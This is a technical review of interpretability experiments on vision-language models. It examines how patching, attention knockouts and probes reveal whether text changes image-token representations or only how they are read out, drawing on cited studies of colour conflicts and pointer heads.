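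The representation run has a similar complication, because image tokens that follow an instruction may carry a copy of it. Later tokens could then read "report colour" from the heart's position even if the heart's colour and shape were stored as before. This still counts as image-token recoding, because the text has changed the image-token states, but it would be misleading to say that the model sees the heart differently. One way to check is to average S₂ − S₁ over other pictures, such as blue squares and green circles, and add the result to S₁ for the heart. If this works as well as adding the heart's own difference, the text has probably added a general signal about the task.

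If the vision encoder receives the text, S₁ and S₂ already differ at the first decoder layer, and the representation run combines an encoder change with recoding. To separate the two, the researcher does another run, giving the decoder q₁ and the encoder output from q₂ and letting it compute the image-token states itself. The resulting change in D is due to the encoder, and any further change in D in the representation run is due to recoding.

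### Why every layer must be held

In an image swap, patching all image tokens at one layer can be enough to replace them at all later layers. This works if the image comes first or only identical text precedes it, because the patched states then determine the later image-token states. It doesn't work for a text swap when the text comes before the image, because the image tokens can attend to the text again at the next layer and pick up its influence.

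The averaging example from the previous section, with the text first, shows how quickly this happens. The first image token is 2 under "color" and 6 under "shape" after one layer, and about 1.7 and 13 after two. Now run "shape" and overwrite the image tokens with their "color" values after the first layer only. The first image token is then 2, but the second text token is 15, so the next layer gives

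2 + (0 + 15 + 2)/3 ≈ 7.7.

When the image tokens are patched at only one layer, more than half of the difference between the two runs returns one layer later. In a readout run, the new text would therefore still change how the image tokens are encoded, and part of the representation effect would be counted as readout. A one-layer patch also doesn't change what later tokens already took from the image in earlier layers.

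Later tokens receive information from image tokens only through the image tokens' keys and values, so overwriting these at every image position in every layer is enough. In a causal decoder with the instruction first, this takes little code. The software saves the keys and values of the instruction and image from both runs, combines the instruction's from one run with the image's from the other, and lets the model process the rest of the prompt. With full attention over image and prompt, the researcher has to overwrite the image-token states inside each layer as it runs, because the prompt tokens also depend on the image. In both cases, inserting a run's own states into itself should reproduce its output.

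Meng and colleagues used the same principle on a smaller scale. After inserting a clean state at a token, they kept the outputs of that token's feed-forward networks at their corrupted values, so the clean state could act only by other routes. States from the lowest layers then lost their effect, which implies that the effect had passed through those networks.

Single-layer patches can still help show where an effect arises, but the result depends on what the researcher patches. A full token state contains everything the layers have added so far, whereas the output of one attention or feed-forward sublayer is only a small part of that total. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) restores sublayer outputs in several neighbouring layers at once, because restoring just one has little effect. Salazar and colleagues, who patch full states, found no difference between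 patching single layers and groups of layers.

### Choices that can spoil the result

Noise is still common. In their 2026 work on hallucinated objects, Liu, Zhong and colleagues added noise with three times the natural spread to all visual tokens, which reduced accuracy to chance. That gives a baseline without usable visual information. Meng and colleagues found their results robust to different forms of noise, but the outcome can depend on the amount. Palit and colleagues tried noise factors from 0.1 to 30 and chose 5, because restoration was trivial with less noise and impossible with more. At a few settings, the average restoration score was negative. Salazar and colleagues also found that noise images can make a model use backup routes it does not normally use. A more basic problem for text swaps is that adding noise to an instruction does not turn it into a different instruction, so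 it cannot show what happens when the user asks about colour instead of shape.

Even with matched inputs, a changed answer may not reveal what the patch carried over. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) solve this by building pairs in which each kind of information leads to a different answer. Their images are strips of panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and the model has to name the letter inside a given shape, such as the star. The source and target runs use different images and ask about different shapes. If a patch copies the source's answer, the model names the source's letter. If it copies only the request, the model names the letter inside the source's requested shape in the target image.

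Gandikota and colleagues also patched queries, keys and values separately at the token that names the shape. Copying the queries of eight heads transferred the request in 81.0% of cases. Giving eight heads the source's image keys transferred the layout of the panels in 83.1%. Giving the source's image values to the heads that locate the right panel left the answer unchanged in 95.4%. Patching keys and values separately would also make a cross-patch more precise. Text before an image could change the keys of the heart's tokens, so that later tokens attend to them more, while the values stay the same. The cross-patch assigns this change to the representation route because the cause is in the image tokens, even though the attention weights alone would suggest a readout change.

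**Patching only the last token** is usual for text-only models but can miss most of an effect in vision-language models. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) took runs on oddly coloured objects, such as a blue banana, and inserted states from runs on normally coloured ones. Patching the last token changed the answer from the visible colour to the usual one in 0 to 1% of cases. Patching all tokens did so in 60 to 84%, and patching only text tokens in at most 2%. The researchers conclude that last-token patching fails in these models because visual information is spread over many image tokens.

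Their conclusion holds for the layer they patched, but not for every layer. After the final layer, the last token's state completely determines the answer, so a patch there must transfer the answer. Lietzow and colleagues changed more than half of the answers on images from the same dataset by patching the last token in late layers. A null result at the last token may therefore mean only that the information has not reached that token by the patched layer.

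The cross-patch should replace all image tokens together, because adding up the effects of patching them one by one can misstate the joint effect. In the smallest standard GPT-2, Vig and colleagues found that the effects of individual neurons added up to 4.0, whereas setting all neurons together had an effect of 112.3. Liu, Zhong and colleagues found that the sum was too large in five vision-language models, where the joint effect of a group of components averaged only 32% of the summed size of their individual effects.

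If a ten-token instruction replaces a seven-token one, every image token after it shifts three positions. Most current decoders encode position by rotating queries and keys, which makes their match depend on the distance between tokens. A key patched in from the other run therefore has the wrong distance to the tokens that follow. If the model numbers image tokens row by row, the error is comparable to moving each image patch three columns sideways. The simplest remedy is to choose texts with the same number of tokens (not words). Otherwise, the researcher can save the keys before the rotation and rotate them for their new positions. Comparing two neutral texts, one of each length, shows how much of any remaining difference comes from length alone.

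Restoration scores become unreliable when the total effect, which is their denominator, is close to zero. If the two texts change D by only 0.1 and a patch happens to move it by 0.3, the score is 3. Salazar and colleagues keep only pairs in which the model answers both versions correctly, and clip scores to the range from 0 to 1. Clipping removes extreme values but also turns negative scores into 0, so scores of −1 and +1 average 0.5 instead of 0. It is safer to average the raw changes in D over all pairs, then divide by the average total effect.

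Probabilities can also distort the comparison. With two possible answers, raising D from 0 to 2 increases the probability of the favoured answer from 50% to 88%, but raising it from 4 to 6 adds only about 1.5 points. The logit difference, D, rises by 2 in both cases, but it covers only the answers a researcher has chosen in advance. In one of Salazar and colleagues' tests with noise images, the correct position ranked first among the four permitted words in every case, yet the restoration score was only 0.08 because the model was assigning its probability to words outside the list, such as "center". Reporting the model's top answer alongside D would reveal this.

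A cross-patched run also combines text and image-token states that never occur together in ordinary use, and the mismatch itself might affect the output. Inserting image-token states from a paraphrase of q₁ is a useful control. If replacing "focus on the shape" with "attend to the form" moves D by 0.7, a representation effect of 0.8 is weak evidence that the text changed what the model represents in the image.

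### What each test can support

Probing and attention knockout answer narrower questions than patching. A probe can detect colour in the image tokens even if the answer doesn't depend on it. *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (2020), the shorter conference version of Vig and colleagues' work, makes this objection to probing in general. Attention knockout shows whether a route is necessary, while patching between two ordinary inputs is better suited to showing whether the model normally uses it.

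Freezing the image tokens resembles the readout run, but it stops all later updates to them, including those that depend only on the image. Kim and colleagues' models lost accuracy when the decoder's attention layers did not update the image tokens, so freezing can damage an answer even if the text doesn't change what those tokens represent. The readout run keeps the updates that depend only on the image, because it takes the image-token states from a complete run on the other text.

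| Test | Procedure | A positive result supports | A null result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance check | Change only the text and compare encoder activations and image-token states | The text reaches the stage where a difference appears, though the answer may not depend on it | The text acts only after the stages compared |
| Probe | Train a classifier to read a property, such as colour, from image-token states under each text | The states contain the property, and a score that varies with the text shows a text-conditioned feature | This classifier cannot find the property, which may be present in another form |
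| Cross-patch: representation run | Keep the text and insert image-token states from the run on the other text | The recoded states can move the answer by themselves | They do not move it under the original text but may do so under the new one |
| Cross-patch: readout run | Change the text and hold the original image-token states | The text can move the answer without changing the image tokens | The text does not move the answer unless the image tokens change too |
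| Freezing | Hold image-token states fixed from a chosen layer onward | The answer depends on later updates, which the text may or may not have caused | The answer does not need those updates, or other tokens compensate for them |
| Attention knockout | Block attention from one set of tokens to another | The model needs the route, or the block disturbs it in some other way | The model can answer without the route but may normally use it |
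| Steering | Add a concept vector to the image-token states | Later layers can use this direction, though text may never produce it | This vector has no effect at the chosen layer and strength |

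## When the question follows the image, how does the answer get its visual information?

If the image comes before the question in a causal decoder, the question can change the answer only by changing how the model reads out the image. Visual information can reach the last token from the image tokens (the direct route) or through the question's tokens (the text-mediated route).

### Which route do models use?

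Salazar and colleagues tested this by swapping the image and keeping the question fixed. They gave their main model, Qwen3-VL-4B, three tasks:

- recognition, with questions such as "What is the shape of the object in the image?"
- localisation, such as "Where is the star in the image?"
- spatial relations, such as "Where is the star in relation to the circle?"

Each task uses 400 pictures of coloured shapes on a three-by-three grid. One shape sits at the top, bottom, left or right, and the pictures for spatial relations have a second shape in the centre. The pictures are paired so that the two differ only in what the question asks about. For recognition, a star might become a circle of the same colour in the same place. For the other two tasks, the outer shape moves.

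They also used photographs. For localisation and relations, they mirrored each photograph, which swaps left and right. For recognition, they paired photographs that show different objects but share a question, usually "What is the person holding?".

The researchers patched states from the run on one picture into the run on the other, separately for all image tokens, all question tokens and the last token. They never patched the special tokens that mark the start and end of the image or of a conversation turn.

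One version of the test patches the question tokens at every layer at once. Suppose the picture shows a star, and the patched states come from a run on a picture of a circle. The image tokens still hold the star, while the question tokens hold whatever they took up from the circle. The last token got the shape from the image tokens if the model answers "star", and through the question tokens if it answers "circle".

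| Task | Pictures | Answer follows the question tokens | Answer follows the image tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Drawn shapes | 0% | 100% |
| Recognition | Photographs | 3.3% | 96.7% |
| Spatial relations | Drawn shapes | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| Spatial relations | Photographs | 91.4% | 8.6% |
| Localisation | Drawn shapes | 0% | 100% |
| Localisation | Photographs | 89.9% | 10.1% |

Patching one layer at a time led to the same conclusion. In recognition, patching the image tokens changed the answer throughout most of the network, while patching the question tokens had no effect at any layer. The object's identity therefore stays in the image tokens until it passes to the last token in the later layers. In spatial relations, the answer depended first on the image tokens, then on the question tokens, and then on the last token. Once the question tokens contained the relation, changing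 the image tokens no longer affected the answer.

Localisation is the odd case because the model used the direct route for drawings and the text-mediated route for photographs, even though the question was the same. Salazar and colleagues suggest that photographs contain distractors, so the model may have to pick out the object before it can report its position. That is plausible, but photographs differ from drawings in many other ways. Adding distractors to the drawings one at a time would test the idea.

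The pattern held in the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL. The 8-billion version departed from it most, with the answer following the question tokens in 79.5% of the drawn relations instead of 98%. Rewording the questions did not change the dominant route. InternVL3.5-4B behaved similarly, but LLaVA-1.5-7B used the question tokens for localisation even with drawings.

### Listing the possible answers can change the route

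The prompts above end with "Answer with a single word". Salazar and colleagues also tried an ending that lists the options, such as "Answer only with circle, square, star, triangle". Accuracy on the drawn shapes was 100% with both endings, but the route for recognition changed. With the list, patching the question tokens in the middle layers often switched the answer to the other picture's shape. This never happened without the list. For relations and localisation, the list changed the size of the patching effects but not the dominant route.

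The list follows the image, so this is a readout change. Possibly, the candidate words are tokens that attend to the image. The word "star" in the list could match a star in the picture, and the last token could pick up the result. Salazar and colleagues patched all question tokens together, so their experiment does not show whether the candidate words or some other part of the prompt holds the information.

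### What happens when a route is cut

The question tokens seem to hold the object's identity even in recognition without a list, where patching them has no effect. Salazar and colleagues tested this by replacing the picture with random noise and inserting the question-token states from the run on the original picture. With drawings, the right shape always scored highest among the permitted answers. With photographs, the right object scored highest in 81.9% of cases, and in 91.7% when they used a plain black or white image instead of noise.

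The question tokens therefore do hold a copy of the object's identity. In the image-swap test, this copy conflicts with the image tokens and has no visible effect on the answer. When the image is only noise, the image tokens hold no conflicting identity, and the copy can determine the answer.

Attention knockouts support the same conclusion. Blocking the last token's attention to the image did not reduce accuracy on any of the three drawn tasks. On photographs, it changed accuracy by between −1.5 and +3.6 percentage points. The model thus normally gets the object's identity from the image tokens but can use the text-mediated route as a backup. Salazar and colleagues note that text-only models also have backup components, but that these usually restore only part of the lost performance.

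Blocking the question tokens' attention to the image reduced accuracy more. On photographs, accuracy fell by 34.9 points for spatial relations, 18.3 for localisation and 2.7 for recognition. These losses roughly match the routes that patching identified, except that blocking the last token's attention to the question tokens lowered accuracy on photographs by at most 1.6 points, even though information about relations should pass through this link. The information may have travelled through the special tokens, which remained unblocked, or the model may have switched to the direct route, but the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

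Patching suggests that LLaVA-1.5-7B also uses the direct route for recognition, but one result fits this less well. When its question tokens could not attend to the image, its accuracy on drawn shapes fell from 100% to 24.5%, the same as its accuracy without an image.

A possible explanation is that both pictures in each pair have their shape in the same place. If the question tokens pass on where the object is, patching them inserts the same location and changes nothing, whereas a knockout removes the location. More generally, swapping images can reveal only information that differs between the two.

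### Why the knockout studies disagreed

Salazar and colleagues describe two earlier knockout studies that reached conflicting conclusions. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo et al., 2025) found that object recognition gets worse when the last token cannot attend to the image, which suggests that visual information reaches the last token directly. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang et al., 2025) concluded that visual information always passes through the question, whatever the task.

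*LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (Takishita, Gala and colleagues, 2025) summarises Zhang and colleagues' account as three stages. Early layers pass general information about the image to the question tokens, middle layers add the details relevant to the question, and later layers pass the combined result to the last token.

*What's in the Image?* found evidence for both routes. It asked InternVL2-76B to "describe the image" for 80 photographs, with and without a knockout, and compared the objects in the two descriptions. A language model matched the objects, and human annotators agreed 95% of the time with its judgements on which were present. The score was F1, which is high only if the knockout description keeps most of the original objects and adds few false ones. In one example, the knockout description kept three objects, lost six and invented three, so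 half of the objects it mentioned were right and a third of the original ones survived, which gives an F1 of 0.4.

The average was also 0.4 when the generated words could not attend to the image at all. The tokens of "describe the image" must therefore hold a rough summary of the picture, even though the phrase is the same for every picture. When these tokens could not attend to the image but the generated words could, F1 fell to zero. A knockout cannot show whether this happened because the model needs the summary or because it was disrupted by prompt tokens without visual information, which never occur in normal use.

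Salazar and colleagues attribute the disagreement to two causes. The studies used different tasks, and the route depends on the task. The studies also relied on knockouts, which measure what a model can do without rather than what it normally uses. Both points are well supported, but they don't fully explain the disagreement. When Salazar and colleagues blocked the direct route in LLaVA-1.5, the score on drawn shapes fell by only 0.5 points, whereas Neo and colleagues found that blocking it hurt recognition. Salazar and colleagues did not test LLaVA on Neo and colleagues' photographs, so the pictures, the prompts or the exact choice of blocked tokens might account for the difference.

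The effect of an attention knockout also depends on which layers it covers. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, stopped all tokens after the image from attending to an object's tokens, four layers at a time. This impaired naming and locating the object most in the early to middle layers of two LLaVA-1.5 models, and in the middle to late layers of InternVL3.5-8B. Blocking the same range of layers in different models could therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether a route matters.

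### What queries, keys and values contribute

The two routes describe which tokens visual information passes through, but not what it consists of at each step. Gandikota and colleagues investigated this in Qwen3-VL-8B, with the strips of lettered shapes described earlier. A typical question asks for the letter inside the star, and the prompt ends with "Answer:", so the colon is the last token. They tested all 1,152 attention heads one at a time, selected the most effective and measured their combined effect on 500 new pairs of runs. They found three steps:

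1. At the word "star", 16 heads in layers 15 to 21 match the word against the picture. Their output is a pointer, which carries the location of the right panel but not its letter.
2. Another 16 heads, mostly in layers 19 to 23, carry the pointer from this word to the colon.
3. At the colon, 32 heads in layers 19 to 34 use the pointer to attend to the panel, and they bring back the letter.

The evidence for a pointer comes from patching between runs with different pictures and different requested shapes. When the researchers replaced the outputs of the heads in step 1 with those from the other run, the model named the letter in its own picture at the other run's location in 85.9% of cases. Replacing the outputs of the same number of random heads from the same layers had this effect in at most 0.1% of cases. Replacing the values that the heads in step 2 read had it in 87.5%.

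In step 1, copying only the queries transferred the requested shape, and copying only the image keys transferred the layout of the panels. Copying both transferred the pointer in 95.0% of cases.

In step 3, queries and values have clearly different effects. Suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to panel 1, which contains a T, and 10% to panel 3, which contains a K. A query patch might reverse these percentages, so the head mostly retrieves the K. A value patch keeps the percentages but replaces the T with whatever letter the other picture has in panel 1. In the experiment, patching the queries of the 32 heads made the model name the letter at the other run's location in 74.0% of cases. Patching the image values made it name the other picture's letter at the original location in 93.7% of cases.

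Changing the question but keeping the same picture acts more like the query patch. Asking about the heart instead of the star changes the queries at the shape word, which changes the pointer, which in turn changes the queries at the colon.

In this task, a single answer uses both routes. The panel's location passes through the question, while the letter goes directly from the image to the last token. This makes the explanation for the LLaVA result above more plausible, though Gandikota and colleagues found the pointer in a different model. It also means that "direct" should describe the route one piece of information takes, such as the letter, rather than the route of the whole answer.

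Gandikota and colleagues also found a backup route. When they blocked the 32 heads at the colon from attending to the image, the model still gave the right letter in 88.2% of cases, because tokens between the shape word and the colon had also attended to the image. When they blocked those tokens as well, the model was right in only 2.6% of cases. Still, the 32 heads were nearly sufficient. When only they and the shape word could attend to the image, the model was right in 95.1% of cases, compared with 4.8% when random heads replaced the 32.

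**Different questions use mostly different heads.** Schaumlöffel and colleagues digitally removed an object from a photograph, then replaced the outputs of individual heads at the prompt tokens with their outputs from the original photograph. They did this both when asking whether the object was present and when asking for its coordinates. Only a few heads had a large effect in either task, and the two tasks' top ten heads had only two in common in LLaVA and one in InternVL. However, switching off the heads that matter for recognising an object also made the model much worse at locating it, so the tasks are not independent.

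**The question's language changes the words of the answer but barely changes the visual information the heads fetch.** Gandikota and colleagues also had the model name a coloured shape in English, German, French or Chinese. The 32 heads contributed almost the same information when only the language changed (cosine similarity 0.95), but different information when only the picture changed (0.50). The researchers then inserted the heads' outputs from a run with a different picture and language. The model named the other picture's shape in 82.0% of cases, but always in the language of its own question. A different set of 16 heads determined the language.

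**The words a model has already written also affect how it reads out the image.** If several panels contain the requested shape, the model writes a list of letters. After each letter, the state at the comma encodes how far along the strip the list has got. Gandikota and colleagues took this state from a run that had just written the letter from panel 4 and inserted it into a run that had written nothing and whose matching panels were 1, 2, 3 and 6. The model then started with panel 6, the next match after panel 4, in 98.4% of cases.

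### Do image tokens stay the same through the decoder?

Even where the question cannot alter the image tokens, the decoder could still change them from layer to layer. Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, argue that it hardly does. They studied PaliGemma-3B, whose decoder has 18 layers (numbered 0 to 17), with the prompt "How many objects are in the image?" and 100 to 200 images. They saved the image-token states from layers 2 to 4 and inserted them into layers 15 to 17. They then compared the model's word probabilities with (Q) and without (P) the patch, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

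KL = Σ P(w) log(P(w)/Q(w)), summed over all words w.

The average was 0.20 for the image tokens and 34.23 for the text tokens, where 0 means identical probabilities. *Process-then-Retrieve*, a study with almost the same title, also reports that early layers barely modify the image embeddings in both PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL.

A divergence of 0.20 is small but not negligible. With natural logarithms, changing the probabilities of two answers from 90% and 10% to 62% and 38% produces a divergence of about 0.20. The top answer stays the same but becomes much less probable.

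The more serious problem is that the patch is applied at layers 15 to 17, so near the end of the decoder that few or no layers remain in which a later token could read the altered image states. By then, the answer may depend very little on the image tokens, whatever they contain. Salazar and colleagues found this for spatial relations in Qwen3-VL, where patching the image tokens stopped having an effect once the question tokens had taken up the information. A low divergence therefore shows that the late image states matter little to the answer, but it is little evidence of whether they resemble the early ones.

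When Shanbhag and colleagues inserted the early image states into the middle layers instead, the divergence was 0.89, more than four times as high. They call this moderate and do not take it to mean that the visual content changed. But one would expect such a divergence if the decoder had changed the image tokens by then and other tokens still needed information from them.

The comparison with text is also uneven because the patched text tokens include the last one, whose final state directly determines the next word. Replacing that state with one from layer 4 discards most of the computation behind the prediction, so a very large divergence is almost inevitable.

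Shanbhag and colleagues also measured how similar each image token is to itself one layer later. The cosine similarity stayed high through the first ten layers and fell to about 0.91 between layers 14 and 15. Even when similarity from one layer to the next is high, the total change can still be large. If every layer turned a vector in a new direction, with a similarity of 0.95 each time, the similarity after ten layers would be 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. They also found that the amount each layer adds to the image tokens rises steeply in the last three layers.

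The decoder makes an image token's position in the picture easier to read from the token's state. Schaumlöffel and colleagues trained probes to predict this position. The probes did poorly at the end of the vision encoder and in the first decoder layers, then improved rapidly and did best at layers 12 and 13 in the two LLaVA models and layer 7 in InternVL.

Kim and colleagues found a similar change in the words that image tokens correspond to. When the tokens entered the decoder of their LLaVA model, the closest word embeddings were unrelated strings such as "_status". At the output, the same tokens at a cat's tail and belly corresponded to "tail" and "belly".

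Kim and colleagues' models without attention updates to the image tokens also show how much those updates help. Besides the loss on vision-centred tasks reported above, the 3-billion-parameter version fell from 27.4 to 10.7 on reading text and charts, but only from 67.5 to 64.6 on questions that depend more on knowledge. The 7-billion version lost less in every category. Because these models were trained separately, the results show that a model learns to see better when its decoder can update the image tokens, but not how much a finished model relies on any particular update.

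Takishita and colleagues tested fully trained models, mainly of the LLaVA type, on 2,840 parts of animals and people, such as a dog's eye or a horse's hoof. They converted the states of the image tokens at each part into scores for every word in the vocabulary and checked how highly the right word ranked, measured as 1 − log(rank)/log(vocabulary size). With a vocabulary of 32,000 words, a rank of 1 gives 1 and a rank of 8 gives about 0.8, which is roughly the models' average.

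They then blocked attention between the part's tokens and the rest of the image. Blocking it only in the decoder lowered the score slightly, while blocking it in both the encoder and the decoder lowered it a lot. When they blocked it only in the encoder, the decoder made up most of the loss. A decoder may therefore do little to combine information from different patches when the encoder has already done so, and much more when it hasn't. The prompt contained no question, so this work depended on the image alone.

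This partly supports Shanbhag and colleagues, since good image tokens depended little on the decoder's attention. But tokens can still change when attention is blocked, because the feed-forward networks still update them and tokens of the same part can still attend to each other.

Chowdhury, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision–Language Models*, looked for layers where models can skip work on image tokens. At all image positions, they replaced the outputs of a layer's weight matrices, including the keys and values, with fixed averages. This did little harm across many early and late layers but much more in the middle layers, roughly 14 to 21 in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. When they skipped the layers that seemed safe by a 3% tolerance, four models kept around 94% of their accuracy with 55% less computation.

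Their result is evidence against the idea that image tokens need no processing at all, but it doesn't isolate the effect of updating those tokens. If all image tokens in a layer have the same average key and value, the question tokens can't read anything specific from them there. The damage in the middle layers could therefore come from missing updates, blocked reading or both. An experiment could separate these causes by skipping the updates to the image tokens but leaving their keys and values as they would normally be, so that the question tokens can still read them.

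### Change with depth and change with text

Calling image tokens "static" can mean that they change little from one layer to the next, or that they do not depend on the text. If h(ℓ, q) is an image token's state after layer ℓ when the question is q, the first meaning is that h(ℓ+1, q) − h(ℓ, q) is small, and the second is that h(ℓ, q₂) − h(ℓ, q₁) is zero for any two questions q₁ and q₂. Either difference can be zero while the other is large.

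The table shows invented states for the position of a red heart at an early and a late decoder layer. The two numbers in each state are the strengths of colour and shape.

| | Same for both questions | Different for each question |
|---|---|---|
| Little change with depth | (1, 1) → (1, 1) | Colour question: (1.5, 1) → (1.5, 1); shape question: (1, 1.5) → (1, 1.5) |
| Large change with depth | (1, 1) → (3, 2) | Colour question: (1, 1) → (3, 1); shape question: (1, 1) → (1, 3) |

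When the image comes before the question, LLaVA belongs in the lower left because its decoder changes the image tokens considerably, but in the same way for every question. A model with a query-aware connector could be in the upper right if the connector adapts the image tokens to the question and the decoder then changes them very little.

Shanbhag and colleagues tested only the rows of this table, comparing early and late states under a single prompt. The columns could also differ in PaliGemma, because its image tokens can attend to a prompt that follows them. They measured a small amount of this attention, with an average weight of 0.00036 from an image token to a text token, compared with 0.00065 to another image token. Testing whether it changes the image tokens appreciably would require asking PaliGemma two questions about the same picture and comparing the image-token states at the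 same layer.

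## When an answer goes against the image, was the image misrepresented or misread?

When asked the colour of a blue banana in a picture, a vision-language model sometimes answers "yellow". One explanation is that the model's knowledge of bananas overwrites the blue in the image tokens, so the representation itself is wrong. The other is that the image tokens keep the blue but later tokens fail to use it.

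Placing the image before the question doesn't rule out that the image was misrepresented. This order stops the question from changing the image tokens, but the expectation that bananas are yellow is in the decoder's weights. A feed-forward layer that detects a banana could add "yellow" to the image tokens whatever question follows.

### Is the blue still there?

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues looked for colour information inside ten models, using 493 pictures of everyday objects in an unusual colour, each paired with a picture of the same object in its normal colour. At the final layer, the visible colour scored higher than the usual one in 58% of pictures for the worst model, the 8-billion-parameter InternVL2, and in 96% for the best. Every model is therefore less likely to call a blue banana yellow than blue, though the mistake is not rare in InternVL2.

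If these errors happened because a model represented the colour weakly or not at all, its internal states for the blue and yellow bananas should be closer together when it answers incorrectly. The researchers measured the distance between these states shortly before the layer where the visible colour usually overtakes the expected one. Depending on the model, the average distance for correct answers was 0.81 to 1.20 times the average for incorrect answers. The difference was statistically significant in four models, and in three of those the distance was larger for incorrect answers.

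They also trained probes on the internal states of the seven smaller models. A tenth of the way through the decoder, every probe had an AUC of at least 0.86. (The AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) The probes' confidence was almost the same for successes and failures, but an expectation could still overwrite the colour later in the decoder. The probe at 97% of InternVL2's depth is better evidence. Its AUC was still 1.000, even though the model favoured the usual colour in 212 of the 493 pictures. If the decoder had erased the colour in those 212 cases, the probe should have failed on many of them.

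However, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues do not specify which tokens' states the probes use, so the colour may have been in the image tokens, in later tokens or in both. They also acknowledge that the probes might detect features that correlate with the colour rather than the colour itself. Traces of digital editing could be one such feature.

In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) set a harder test than a probe, which only has to choose between labels. They redrew whole pictures from the image tokens at the decoder's last layer. To do this, they kept three vision-language models frozen and trained a small network and an image generator on ordinary photographs. They then gave the generator image tokens from pictures of animals with the wrong number of legs. Two people counted the legs in the redrawn pictures and found the wrong number, as in the original, in 93.4% to 97.8% of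 cases. The models almost never gave this number when asked.

A generator trained only on ordinary animals would tend to draw the usual number of legs, so the unusual number most likely came from the image tokens. The decoder computes the final image-token states from earlier ones, so visual information in the final states must also have been present in earlier layers, unless the model injects encoder features partway through the decoder. For most of these pictures, then, the models' learned associations had not erased the extra or missing leg from the image tokens.

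### Where the visible colour overtakes the usual one

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also compared the scores of the two answers layer by layer. They used a technique called the logit lens, which applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix to the last token's state after each layer, as if the model had to answer at that point. For each colour, they took the highest score among six written forms, such as "blue" and "Blue". They define the multimodal arbitration crossover (MAC) as the first layer at which the visible colour overtakes the usual one and is still ahead one layer later.

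If the score of "blue" minus that of "yellow" is −2, −1, 0.5 and 1.5 after layers 10 to 13, the crossover is at layer 12, where the difference first becomes positive. In the seven smaller models, the average crossover for colour came between 36% of the way through the decoder (DeepSeek-Janus) and 71% (Qwen2-VL). An early crossover did not make a model reliable. LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL2 crossed at similar depths, 60% and 66%, but the visible colour won in 96% of pictures for one and 58% for the other.

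The researchers report that the final gap between the two scores predicts which models succeed (a rank correlation of 0.85), but the distance between internal states does not (0.20). However, they count a picture as a success if the final gap is positive, so the first correlation nearly follows from the definition. The second result is more informative, and it also holds for individual pictures. Across 3,451 model-picture pairs, the distance predicted success with an AUC of only 0.528.

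The crossover describes what happens at the last token. The patching experiment described earlier shows which tokens supply the colour. In nine models, with 100 pictures each, the researchers inserted states from normally coloured objects into runs on oddly coloured ones, at a layer chosen from the crossover analysis. The table shows how many of the 100 answers switched from the visible colour to the usual one in five of the models.

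| Model | All tokens patched | Image tokens only | Text tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 78 | 77 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Janus | 82 | 83 | 0 |
| InternVL2-8B | 63 | 51 | 1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 82 | 57 | 0 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 84 | 84 | 0 |

Image tokens alone kept 97% to 101% of the full effect in the LLaVA family and DeepSeek-Janus, but only 81% in InternVL2-8B and 70% in Qwen2-VL-7B. They kept all of it in the three larger models.

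Nooralahzadeh and colleagues suggest that Qwen2-VL moves some visual information into the text tokens. Patching the text tokens alone had no effect, but they could still hold a second copy of the colour, because the unchanged image tokens can produce "blue" without it. If so, the copy in the text can also still produce "blue" in some cases when only the image tokens are patched.

Patching only the last token had almost no effect because that token could still read blue from the image tokens in later layers, of which LLaVA-1.5-7B has about 20.

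These experiments show that the colour in a correct answer comes from the image tokens, but they are weaker evidence about wrong answers. The inserted states come from a picture of a yellow banana, so the answer "yellow" may come from that picture rather than from the model's knowledge about bananas overriding what the image shows. The researchers also stress that no answer switched from the usual colour to the visible one, but the inserted states contained no blue that could have caused such a switch.

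Their attempts to correct errors have the same weakness. They computed the average difference between states for oddly and normally coloured pictures and added it at every token, which raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.4 percentage points in three models. In InternVL2, the gain was 3.4 points at layer 3 but 0.3 at layer 26. Adding the difference at every token also changes the image tokens, so the gain does not show that their original content was good enough for a correct answer.

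### Which components choose between image and knowledge?

The text swap by Lietzow and colleagues is a cleaner test, because the picture stays the same and only the question changes, asking for either the visible colour or the usual one. All five models named the visible colour correctly at least 86% of the time. When asked for the usual colour, they were right more than 91% of the time if the picture showed that colour, but between 17.7% and 55.7% of the time if it didn't. So the image overrode the models' knowledge more often than their knowledge overrode the image.

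To find the attention heads responsible, Lietzow and colleagues patched each head's output at the last token from one question's run into the other's. They selected the heads that moved the answer most towards the source run's answer, which gave 8 to 24 heads per model, out of 208 to 1,024. Zeroing the outputs of all these heads changed 68% to 96% of the answers about the usual colour, but only 0.8% to 7.5% of those about the visible colour. They conclude that a model reports the image by default and needs these heads to answer from knowledge instead.

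Some of the heads, mostly earlier ones, affect where information comes from. In Qwen-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, the share of attention that the selected heads gave to the image was 0.19 to 0.24 higher on average when the question was about the visible colour. A few later heads write the colour word itself into the last token's state. The effect can be concentrated in one head or spread across many. Removing one head changed 58.7% of the answers about the usual colour in the 3-billion-parameter PaliGemma, while no single head changed more than 9.4% in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-VL.

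The heads are not specific to colour. The researchers repeated the search on stranger scenes, such as a snowplough clearing sand, and found most of the same heads again. Removing the heads found in these scenes changed 38% to 59% of the answers that came from knowledge and 4% to 14% of those that came from the image. These figures are based on only 17 to 33 pictures per model.

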